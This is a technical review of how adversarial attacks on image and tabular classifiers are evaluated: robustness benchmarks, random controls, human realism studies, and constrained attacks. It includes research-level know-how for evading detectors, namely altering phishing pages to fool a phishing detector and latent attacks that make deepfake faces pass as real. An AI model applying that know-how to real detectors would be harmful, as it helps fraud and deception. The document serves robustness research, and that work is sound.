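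The splitting method estimates how often an unguided attacker would succeed, but it uses the victim model's scores to decide which draws to keep, so an attacker who used it would be making a guided query attack. Webb and colleagues also caution that against a capable adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. Some failures may have zero probability under the chosen distribution.

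### PRBench and adversarial training

PRBench compares training methods for probabilistic robustness, using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 (8/255) or 0.1. CVaR training draws several random changes for each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. AT-PR looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors and trains on that.

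| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 82.32% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 78.62% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 96.59% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 97.01% |

The standard model withstands almost all the small noise but none of AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improves both adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness (robustness to random changes), while training on random changes improves accuracy under noise but leaves accuracy under AutoAttack near zero. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. However, those methods keep more accuracy on unaltered images, and their gains carry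 over better from training images to test images.

The noise columns cover only images that the model classified correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack column covers all test images. Multiplying a noise figure by the model's clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that it classifies correctly under noise. At a radius of 0.03, this share is 93% for the standard model and 84% for the PGD-trained model. At 0.1, the shares are 58% and 81%. Someone who expects only faint random noise would therefore do better with the standard model, despite its lower probabilistic robustness.

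PRBench also reports the share of images with a PR of at least 99%, which is 89.82% for the standard model and 98.01% for the PGD model. Each image's PR is estimated from 100 draws, which are too few to tell reliably whether it meets the threshold. An image with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 draws and so being counted as meeting the threshold. The average PR is much more precise because it pools about a million draws across the test set.

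### A cautious choice of distribution

PRBench's noise scores assume the researcher knows the distribution of the changes, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. One response is to give more weight to the worst draws. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) describes a 2021 proposal by Rice and colleagues to raise each draw's loss to a power q, average the results and take the q-th root. For four draws with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, this gives 1 when q is 1 and 2 when q is 2, and it approaches the maximum of 4 as q grows. But this measure is hard to compute during training, and no clear rule connects q to the robustness of the trained model.

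In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a conservative score, the lowest probabilistic robustness under any distribution in an allowed set. They prove that, averaged over the data, this score can't exceed probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in the set or fall below worst-case robustness. If the set includes distributions that always make the same change to a given image, and that change can vary by image, the score equals worst-case robustness.

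In practice, they train a small network to output a mixture of Gaussians that causes as many errors as possible within the budget. The table shows their results for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of the images the model classified correctly before the attack. The four middle rows differ in what the learned distribution may depend on.

| Change | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
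| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same for every image | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

At 16/255, the choice of distribution alone lowers the score from 97% to 65%. The learned distributions are probably not the worst in their sets. Distributions that may depend on the image include those that are the same for all images, so their lowest score can't be higher than the lowest score of a shared distribution. But in the table, the learned image-dependent distribution scores 84.17% and the shared one 73.25%, so the search must have missed worse distributions. The learned scores are therefore upper bounds on the conservative score, just as a white-box attack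 gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues say their score is meant for assessors, not as a new attack. Learning the distribution requires the victim's gradients, so the score doesn't measure what someone intervening at random could do. It also doesn't overturn PRBench's ranking of training methods. Every model in the main comparison across datasets had almost zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so the results don't show whether adversarially trained models keep their lead when the distribution is chosen against them.

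### The weakest attacker and the control

A random condition can represent a real attacker who has no access to any model and cannot choose among draws. The success rate should then come from one draw per image, averaged over repeated runs, and the draws should come from a distribution that such an attacker could plausibly use.

Random search can also serve as a control for a guided attack. If random changes from the same permitted set do as well, the guidance adds nothing, and any success comes from the changes themselves. Random changes did at least as well as Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack, although that attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 30 points and would have looked effective without the comparison.

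A random control should get the same number of attempts as the attack it is compared with, and the same access to the victim model's outputs. An attack that takes 200 gradient steps makes about 400 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately, so a fair control could test 400 random changes and keep the best. If the attack can't query the victim model, as in a transfer attack, the control should submit a single random change.

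A badly chosen distribution can make the control too easy to beat. Within an ℓ∞ budget ε, changing every pixel by exactly ε with a random sign typically shifts a linear model's output about 1.7 (√3) times as far as drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε. For attacks on a few generating factors, such as CADE, the control needs to draw from the same range of factor settings that the guided attack is allowed to reach. Random changes to these factors may already do considerable damage, so only the guided attack's margin over them is evidence that its search works.

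## Four meanings of realism and how each is tested

Random changes to pose, lighting or other generating factors can cause many errors, but the results are adversarial examples only if the correct answer stays the same. Researchers often defend such changes as "realistic", a word that covers four separate properties:

- **Preserved label:** people would still give the altered input the same answer.
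- **Imperceptibility:** people do not notice a change.
- **Plausibility:** the input could have come from the source of the other data.
- **Feasibility:** an attacker could bring the change about.

The threat model determines how much imperceptibility, plausibility and feasibility matter. Imperceptibility matters if a person looks at the inputs, and plausibility matters if the defender screens for unusual ones. An attack that nobody could carry out may still expose a weakness, but it poses no direct threat.

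An input can have some of these properties and lack others:

| Change | Same label | Imperceptible | Plausible | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pixel noise on a camera's picture of a stop sign | Yes | Yes | No | Only with access to the image file |
| A small sticker on the sign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bar across the top of a handwritten 1 | No, it now reads as 7 | Only to someone who never saw the original | Yes | Yes |

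The loan applicant in CADE's motivating example is a harder case. The altered application shows an income of 50,000 instead of 40,000 and a matching debt-to-income ratio, so it looks ordinary. If the applicant lied, they are no more likely to repay, so the correct label stays the same, but the lie works only if the lender doesn't check. If the applicant really got a raise, the change is feasible, but they may now be a good risk, and approving the loan may be correct. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no test of the numbers alone can determine which application is an adversarial example.

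### What a small norm leaves open

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) state the usual assumption behind norm budgets for images, that people will see a slightly changed image as the same and give it the same label. But a norm measures the size of a change, not its effect on what the image depicts. In a 28-by-28-pixel digit with values from 0 to 1, ten white pixels could turn a 1 into a 7, a change with an ℓ2 size of √10, or about 3.2. Brightening every pixel by 0.2 is a larger change, with an ℓ2 size of 5.6, but leaves the digit readable.

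Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, used online studies with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to test whether images that are close under an Lp-norm look similar to people. They found that images within commonly used perturbation budgets could still look different from the originals. Images can also look the same without being close under a norm, since a slight shift of the whole picture can change many pixel values substantially.

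Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small changes to an input that would change its correct label, as judged by people, but not the model's prediction. They found such changes even within perturbation budgets for which a model was provably robust. The model gets these inputs wrong because its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes.

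Ordinary attacks can also accidentally make an image's original label wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a small human study on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best CIFAR-10 model. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Their model's robust accuracy of about 74% is 26 points below a perfect score but only about 16 points below this estimated human level.

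Small changes can be infeasible too. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) attacked a phishing detector that classifies web pages from a table of their features. One version of the attack could move each numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range. The detector misclassified 99.8% of the altered rows, but only 19.4% satisfied rules extracted from real pages.

### Asking people whether an image looks real

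Norms offer even less assurance for unrestricted attacks, which don't limit the change to the pixels. Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test such attacks on people. They start with an image that has exactly one correct label and that the victim model classifies correctly. An altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often choose is the same for both versions.
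2. The model gives the altered version a different label.
3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating of unaltered images.

The third condition compares averages, so it describes an attack as a whole rather than one image. It also doesn't distinguish imperceptible changes from plausible ones, because participants judge one image at a time. A blue car convincingly recoloured red would pass, although anyone who saw both versions would notice the change.

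The main study had 346 participants, 50 to 74 for each of six attacks. Each rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues excluded people who failed tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention. The victim model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and every altered image participants saw had fooled it.

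Participants did not say what the images showed, so their ratings don't test whether the label was preserved. This matters most for an attack called ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between the average ratings of real and altered images does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If people rate real images 0.5 points higher on average, and the study's estimate of this gap has a standard error of 0.4, the usual test at the 5% level will find no significant difference about three times in four. With fewer participants, the attack would be even more likely to pass as imperceptible.

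An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap between real and altered images' scores is too large, and the attacker must show that the data rule this out. Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 points and use two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that real images score more than 0.2 points higher than altered images, and the other must reject the hypothesis that they score more than 0.2 points lower. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

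These invented results show how the two approaches differ:

| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.20 to 0.30 | No | No |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, people can tell the images apart slightly, but the study shows that the difference is smaller than the tolerance.

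Fazlija and colleagues based their tolerance of 0.2 on how much the average rating of real images varied with who rated them. For each of three attacks, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. In the experiment with the widest spread, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. The standard deviation across groups was 0.03 to 0.04, so the tolerance is generous to the attacker. The analysis also uses a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings of the same image and repeated ratings by the same person.

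### How the six attacks did

SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The table lists each attack's success rate against the ResNet-50 and its average ratings. In the last column, a lower Fréchet distance is supposed to mean more realistic images.

| Attack | Success | People, altered | People, real | GPT-4o, altered | Fréchet distance |
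|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 1,329 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 548 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 696 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1,865 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 793 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The smallest gap, 1.1 points for AdvPP, is more than five times the tolerance of 0.2, and the data leave little doubt that the true gaps exceed that tolerance. The size of the gaps matters because neither a failed equivalence test nor a non-significant difference proves by itself whether people can see the changes.

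The ratings of real images also varied with the attack. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments were less confident that real photographs were real, and they took about four minutes longer to finish. An attack's rating is therefore best compared with the rating of real images in the same experiment. SemAdv's images have a slightly higher average rating than ACA's, but ACA's average is closer to that of the real images in its experiment.

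These results may overstate how visible the attacks are in other settings. Subtler changes might fool an undefended model, and people asked to look for edits probably notice more than people who aren't. Fazlija and colleagues partly addressed the choice of attack with a seventh experiment, which tested a transfer attack designed to make the smallest change that works. The attack fooled the ResNet-50 on only 3.6% of images, and the gap was still 1.0 points.

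### Automatic substitutes for human judges

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Rating all 2,966 images for one attack would have cost about $5. GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real images a positive rating, meaning that they looked real. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. On average, it rated AdvPP's images as probably real, although people did not. A negative rating from GPT-4o was therefore useful evidence that an attack was visible, but a positive one could not replace a human study. Newer models may agree with people more closely.

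Many papers use measures that take less effort and involve no judge. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions in two images. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images. Both need the original image. FID compares two collections of images, using the averages and correlations of features that the Inception network extracts from them. A collection can score well on FID even if individual images look wrong.

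Fazlija and colleagues used the same Fréchet distance as FID but extracted the features with a newer network, DINOv2. NCF scored best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ranking. Sample size may explain part of the reversal. Fréchet distances estimated from few images tend to be too high, and the researchers used only successful adversarial examples, about 2,700 for NCF but 241 for AdvPP.

They also tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure's ranking of the images matched people's exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. The highest correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and at most 0.17 for each of the other four attacks. SSIM had the lowest correlation for SemAdv, at 0.07. Rankings from TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, matched people's most consistently,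 but its correlation was close to zero for several attacks.

Noise in the human ratings must account for some of the disagreement. NCF's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, so even an excellent measure might not have predicted their ratings well. This explanation is weaker for AdvPP, where images received about ten ratings each and the best correlation was still only 0.10.

### What makes a row of a table valid

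People can judge an image at a glance, but most can't tell whether someone has altered a row of financial or medical data. Norms are also harder to interpret for tables. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms make sense only if all features are numerical and share a scale. Without rescaling, adding one year to someone's age counts as much as adding one dollar to their income.

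Researchers therefore state explicitly which rows are valid. Simonetto and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint:

- Immutability specifies which features the attacker can't change, such as the interest rate that a lender sets.
- Boundaries give the lowest and highest permitted values.
- Types specify whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. A yes-or-no feature can't be 0.5.
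- Relationships connect features. The debt-to-income ratio must equal debt divided by income, and a web address can't be shorter than the host name inside it.

Immutability concerns feasibility, while the other constraints mostly concern plausibility. A row can satisfy all the other constraints and still require a change the attacker couldn't make, such as doubling their income.

Simonetto and colleagues specified the relationships from knowledge of each field, while Ben-Tov and colleagues extracted them automatically from the training data. Ben-Tov and colleagues' denial constraints list conditions that should not all hold for a pair of rows. For loans, a constraint might forbid one applicant from having a higher income than another, the same debt, and a debt-to-income ratio at least as high. If a real applicant earns 40,000 and owes 10,000, this rule rejects an altered row with an income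 of 50,000, the same debt and a ratio of 0.25. It accepts the correct ratio of 0.20, but also an incorrect ratio of 0.22.

A set of extracted constraints can therefore reject genuine rows or accept broken ones. Its completeness is the share of genuine rows it accepts, and its soundness is the share of deliberately broken rows it rejects. On a dataset about bank customers, the 5,000 constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose had 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. Valiant's algorithm, an older method, produced 51,000 constraints with 99.1% completeness but only 7.9% soundness.

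### Success before and after enforcing constraints

CaFA, the attack developed by Ben-Tov and colleagues, works in three stages:

1. Extract denial constraints from the training data.
2. Run a version of PGD that keeps every feature within its type and range, scales each step to the feature's range, and then reduces the number of features changed.
3. Use a constraint solver to alter some features again until the row satisfies the extracted constraints.

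The table compares CaFA with ordinary PGD, which had a very loose budget. The attacked models are simple neural networks that detect phishing pages, predict whether customers will buy a bank service, or predict whether people have high incomes. "Valid" means a row satisfies the denial constraints, and "before" and "after" refer to the solver stage.

| Dataset | Attack | Misclassified, before | Misclassified and valid, before | Misclassified, after | Misclassified and valid, after |
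|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | PGD | 100% | 0.3% | 95.8% | 2.3% |
| Phishing | CaFA | 94.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 58.5% |
| Bank | PGD | 100% | 4.9% | 30.9% | 14.1% |
| Bank | CaFA | 78.1% | 16.0% | 44.7% | 27.3% |
| Income | PGD | 100% | 3.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Income | CaFA | 87.5% | 20.4% | 65.2% | 32.4% |

The solver undoes many of CaFA's misclassifications, but it makes enough rows valid to raise the share that are both valid and misclassified. These rates appear to cover all test rows. If so, leaving the income data unchanged would score about 12%.

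PGD's success rate on the phishing data is 100% if invalid rows count as successes and 0.3% if they count as failures. CaFA's 58.5% shows that the first figure overstates the detector's vulnerability and the second understates it. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of tabular models, reports that ignoring constraints overestimates robustness and leads to poorer choices of model and defence. One would expect this overestimate if invalid rows count as failed attacks.

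Researchers disagree about whether constraints protect a model. Sheatsley and colleagues earlier enforced Valiant's constraints on the phishing data, achieved attack success rates of at most 60%, and concluded that the constraints made models more robust. CaFA reached 87.6% under the same kind of constraints, so much of the apparent protection came from a weak attack. But CaFA's success rate on that dataset drops to 58.5% under denial constraints. On the bank data, it fell from about 78% to 30% as Ben-Tov and colleagues moved from a poor set of constraints to a good one. More accurate constraints do seem to leave the attacker fewer options.

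### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

Simonetto and colleagues combine a fast gradient attack with a slower evolutionary search, which runs only on rows where the gradient attack fails. The gradient attack adapts its step size as APGD does and subtracts a penalty from the loss for each violated constraint. After each step, it also recalculates any feature that a formula determines, such as the debt-to-income ratio. This repair makes the attack much stronger against some models. On the credit data, it lowered one network's accuracy under the gradient attack from 30.4% to 6.3%.

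They count invalid rows as failed attacks, so their results measure success only after the constraints are enforced. They also attack only one class in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. The table shows accuracy on that class for the most and least vulnerable of five models, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Data | Model | No attack | Gradient attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
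| Phishing addresses | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| Phishing addresses | STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.0% |
| Credit | RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Credit | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Intensive care | STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The botnet data has 360 constraints, far more than the other datasets, and the gradient attack found no valid adversarial examples for any of the five models. But the evolutionary search reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero and, with ten times as many rounds, did the same to two other models. Like masked gradients, constraints can therefore stop a particular search without removing the adversarial examples. STG and TabTransformer withstood even the longer search. They may be robust on this data, or the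 search may still be too weak.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, later ran the combined attack on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, large models that can classify new tables without retraining. The models' accuracy on the credit data fell to 8.5% and 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG. Djilani and colleagues could not use CaFA for comparison because its method of extracting constraints could not handle their datasets, which had 28 to 186 features. Ben-Tov and colleagues had used tables with only 10 to 13.

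### From a valid row to a working phishing page

A valid row is a list of numbers, but a phisher needs a working page that produces them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build such pages from 11 real phishing sites. For one site, the attack required a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, and code that sends an email. They added the code to a part of the page that never runs. The altered page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer classified it as phishing.

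The best versions of the attack succeeded on six of the 11 sites (about 55%). With so few sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 79%. In this small test, enforcing the denial constraints produced a higher rate of valid rows but no more working attacks than simply changing as few features as possible. The extracted constraints had missed some subtle relationships, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links.

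### Updating dependent features

Itzhakev and colleagues keep changes coherent in another way. They train regression models to predict each dependent feature from the features that influence it, then use the predictions to update the row after an attack. Some relationships have an exact formula. For example, if a patient who is 1.80 metres tall goes from 90 to 80 kilograms, their body mass index must fall from 27.8 to 24.7. Regression can also handle looser relationships, such as how an employee's performance rating depends on completed projects and client satisfaction. The dependencies must not form a cycle. CADE uses a causal model for the same purpose.

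To test plausibility, Itzhakev and colleagues measure how unusual an altered row is among genuine rows of the class the model predicts for it. If an attack turns a loan rejection into an approval, they compare the altered application with those of approved applicants. An income that is ordinary among all applicants might be unusual among approved applicants. They also check whether the model relied on different features from those it normally uses for that class.

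This comparison can flag ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. A genuine applicant whom the model wrongly approves may look unusual among approved applicants, so genuine misclassified rows would make a useful control. An attack can also be infeasible even if its row looks ordinary. The applicant who claims to earn 50,000 would pass a plausibility test but fail if the lender asked for a payslip.

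## Fair comparison with norm-bounded baselines

A pixel budget and a budget in a generator's latent space have no common unit. Cai and colleagues gave PGD an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and let CADE move each latent variable by up to 30% of its range on Pendulum and 70% on CelebA. If the latent variable for the light's angle followed the true angle, which spans 45 degrees, the Pendulum budget would allow a move of 13.5 degrees either way. The shadow would shift across the picture and change some pixels by far more than 8 levels. PGD can't move a shadow within its budget, but it can change every pixel separately, which CADE can't.

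CADE and PGD each allow changes that the other doesn't, so a higher success rate could come from a better search or from a looser perturbation budget. Converting one budget into the other doesn't settle which, because CADE doesn't limit the size of pixel changes and PGD doesn't keep images close to those the generator could produce. Each attack's changes therefore look large when measured on the other's scale.

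### Success against budget

A partial remedy is to plot each attack's success rate against its budget, which makes it harder to pick one flattering budget. Cai and colleagues did this for CADE, whose success rose with its budget on both datasets. The zero-budget point on the curve is also a useful check. At that point, a pixel attack returns the original image and causes no new errors, while CADE returns the generator's reconstruction, which may already fool the victim model. Measuring those errors separately is called a reconstruction control.

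The two curves have different horizontal axes. Stretching one axis can change which curve is higher, so overlaying them is not a valid comparison.

### Equal realism or equal success

Researchers can instead raise each attack's budget until people rate its images a set amount below real ones, and then compare success rates. This method suits attacks whose images must pass human inspection, but at about £215 per human study, testing two attacks at five budgets each would cost about £2,150. Errors in the ratings also make the matched success rates less certain. If success rises by 10 points for each 0.1 increase in the rating gap, and the gap has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval for the matched success rate extends about 10 points either way.

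The reverse method is to raise each attack's budget until both fool the same share of images, then compare how the images look. This prevents a weak attack from ranking higher just because its images look better. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), the PerC-AL attack has the best FID, but the victim models are almost as accurate on its images as on unaltered ones.

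When two attacks are compared at equal success rates, the one that looks better may change between 30% and 80% success, and the two may succeed on different images. Most papers also judge appearance with automatic metrics, and several metrics can be wrong about the same image. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes image changes crafted to mislead LPIPS that also misled other metrics.

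### Equal computation and tuning

On CelebA, Cai and colleagues ran CADE for 200 steps, PGD for 10 and the ℓ∞ version of APGD for 5 instead of its usual 100. The short runs didn't lower the success rates of PGD and APGD in the white-box test on the undefended ResNet-50, where both pixel attacks succeeded on every image. The effect of the short runs on transfer is harder to predict, because more steps don't always improve transfer.

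Equal step counts wouldn't guarantee equal compute either. Each CADE step runs the image generator as well as the classifier, and someone has to train the generator first. The training compute is spread across all the images the attacker makes, so the amount per image is large for ten images but trivial for a million.

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, chose strong parameters for three attacks, clipped the results to an ℓ∞ limit and compared the images with SSIM. The limit holds all three attacks to the same maximum change per pixel, but it may put the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because that attack keeps the ℓ2 size small and can put much of its change into a few pixels. A fairer test would give each attack the same number of tuning trials, on images that don't appear in the final comparison.

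### Pareto dominance

One attack Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the Pareto frontier. In this invented example, the rating gap is how much lower people rate an attack's images than real ones.

| Attack | Success | Rating gap | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.5 | 20 |
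| B | 70% | 0.4 | 400 |
| C | 60% | 0.6 | 20 |
| D | 40% | 0.1 | 20 |

B dominates C on success and rating gap, while A, B and D are on the frontier. The choice among those three depends on what the attacker needs. For example, an attacker who must keep the gap below 0.2 can use only D. If computation is also compared, B no longer dominates C, because B needs 20 times as many gradients. Each added measure makes dominance rarer, so researchers should choose the measures before they see the results.

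An attack can be on the frontier and still fail a realism test. Of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested on people, AdvPP, ACA, DiffAttack and NCF are on the frontier, and all four failed. ACA dominates SemAdv, with a success rate of 43% against 14% and a rating gap of 1.87 against 1.98. However, the difference in gaps is small, and neither measure penalises ACA for producing images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

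Combining the measures into one score can be worse. Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks on eight automatic measures, giving 5 points for first place on a measure and none for last. NCF came first with 31 points out of 40, although people gave its images the lowest average rating.

### Sweeping the budget of transfer attacks

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Pareto approach to transfer attacks. Zhao and colleagues had found that nearly all such attacks looked worse than plain PGD at a budget of 16/255. Dai and colleagues argue that PGD looks cleaner only because it is weak, with an average success rate of 32%. They varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255, using 1,000 images and a ResNet-50 surrogate. Stronger attacks reached 32% with much smaller budgets, and at that rate their images scored better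 than PGD's on the quality metrics.

They also propose an addition to existing attacks, called ST, which penalises the largest change to any pixel value. Within the usual budget, it minimises

−L(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖∞,

where L is the classifier's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The largest change is awkward to optimise directly, so they use the identity

λ‖δ‖∞ = max over ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ of z·δ.

For changes of 4, −3 and 0 and a λ of 2, the best z puts all its weight on the first value, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. The attack then alternates between two updates:

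δ_new = Proj(δ + αu − αv)

v_new = Proj₁(v + β(2δ_new − δ)).

Here u is the direction chosen by the original attack, α and β are step sizes, Proj enforces the pixel budget, and Proj₁ keeps the ℓ1 norm of v within λ. The dual variable v grows where changes are large and reduces them, hence the name "primal-dual".

The table shows two attacks with and without ST. MDCSMEF is a version of MEF with shrinking steps. A lower LPIPS means the altered image is more similar to the original.

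| Attack | Budget for about 50% success | Success at 16/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 22/255 | 42.9% | 0.289 |
| MI-FGSM with ST | 20/255 | 44.2% | 0.198 |
| MDCSMEF | 6/255 | 81.2% | 0.214 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 6/255 | 83.0% | 0.199 |

Attacks with and without ST generally use their full budget somewhere in the image, so ST doesn't reduce the largest change. Dai and colleagues suggest that it leaves fewer pixels at the limit. Their figures for PSNR, which depends on the average squared change, support this. Adding ST to MI-FGSM raises PSNR from 26.92 to 29.48 decibels, which means the typical change is about a quarter smaller. To check that ST wasn't just equivalent to using a smaller budget, they also compared it with MI-FGSM at a range of lower budgets, and ST gave higher success for similar image quality.

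The choice of attack matters much more than whether ST is added. Replacing MI-FGSM with MDCSMEF cuts the perturbation budget needed for 50% success from 22/255 to 6/255, while adding ST to MI-FGSM cuts it only to 20/255.

Several features of the study favour its conclusions. The success rates average results on seven victims and the surrogate. If an attack always fools the surrogate, an average of 50% corresponds to 43% on the unseen victims, and PGD's 32% corresponds to 22%. Dai and colleagues also chose λ separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images and quality metrics on which they then reported improvements. All the attacks ran for ten steps, but MDCSMEF averages gradients from several nearby points at each step, so part of its advantage comes from extra computation. The study also has no human ratings. The argument against comparing appearance at one fixed budget still holds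 despite these problems, but the size of ST's improvement is less certain.

### A competition entry and its score

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that won a competition to fool deepfake detectors. The attack changes an image's latent code in a diffusion model so that detectors classify a synthetic face as real. The paper's table compares it with a pixel attack labelled only "traditional", using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a DenseNet-121 victim.

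| Attack | Success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.863 |
| Pixel attack, 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.788 |
| Pixel attack, 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.603 |
| Latent attack | 100% | 0.781 |

The latent attack dominates the pixel attack at 16/255. The comparison with the pixel attack at 8/255 is more informative, because the two attacks have almost the same SSIM, but the latent attack succeeds 100% of the time and the pixel attack 15%.

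That is a very large gap, but the pixel attack was a weak baseline. Pei and colleagues report that traditional methods failed on some images even with no limit on the change. With no limit, an attacker could submit a genuine photograph, so these failures must come from a weak search. The latent attack also started with a small radius and widened it gradually to limit the damage to each image, while the pixel attack used a fixed budget. If the pixel attack had used the smallest of its three budgets that worked on each image, its successful images would have had an average SSIM of about 0.68 instead of 0.60, assuming SSIM depends only on the budget. Its success rate would still have been 43%. All these figures come from one pair of models.

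The competition scored each entry by adding up, over every pairing of a detector and an image, the image's SSIM if it fooled the detector and zero if it didn't. The winning entry scored 2,740 and the runner-up 2,709. We can't tell from these totals whether the winner fooled more detectors or changed the images less. An attack with 90% success and an SSIM of 0.6 gets the same score as one with 60% success and an SSIM of 0.9, though the second might be far more useful against a careful human reviewer. The total can also be the same whether an attack fools all the detectors on half the images or only half the detectors on every image.

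### Defended victims and weak opponents

A victim model trained to resist one kind of change gives an advantage to attacks that make another kind. In Cai and colleagues' CelebA experiments with a ResNet-50 surrogate, PGD and CADE were almost equal against an undefended VGG-16, at 51.2% and 52.7%. Against a VGG-16 trained on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255, PGD fell to 0.2% but CADE only to 47.2%. SAE, a recolouring attack, rose from 16.9% to 19.5%. These results expose a gap in the defended model's protection, but they don't show that CADE or SAE searches better than PGD.

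Fazlija and colleagues chose a victim model trained against ℓ∞ changes for a different reason. They wanted to force attacks to make changes beyond the usual budget. This makes it harder for unrestricted attacks to produce images that look real, but easier for them to fool the model than it would be for pixel attacks. They also tried the images on four undefended models and found almost no correlation between how real the images looked to people and how widely they transferred. But the images were made to fool the defended model, and an attack aimed at an undefended model might succeed with changes that are harder to see.

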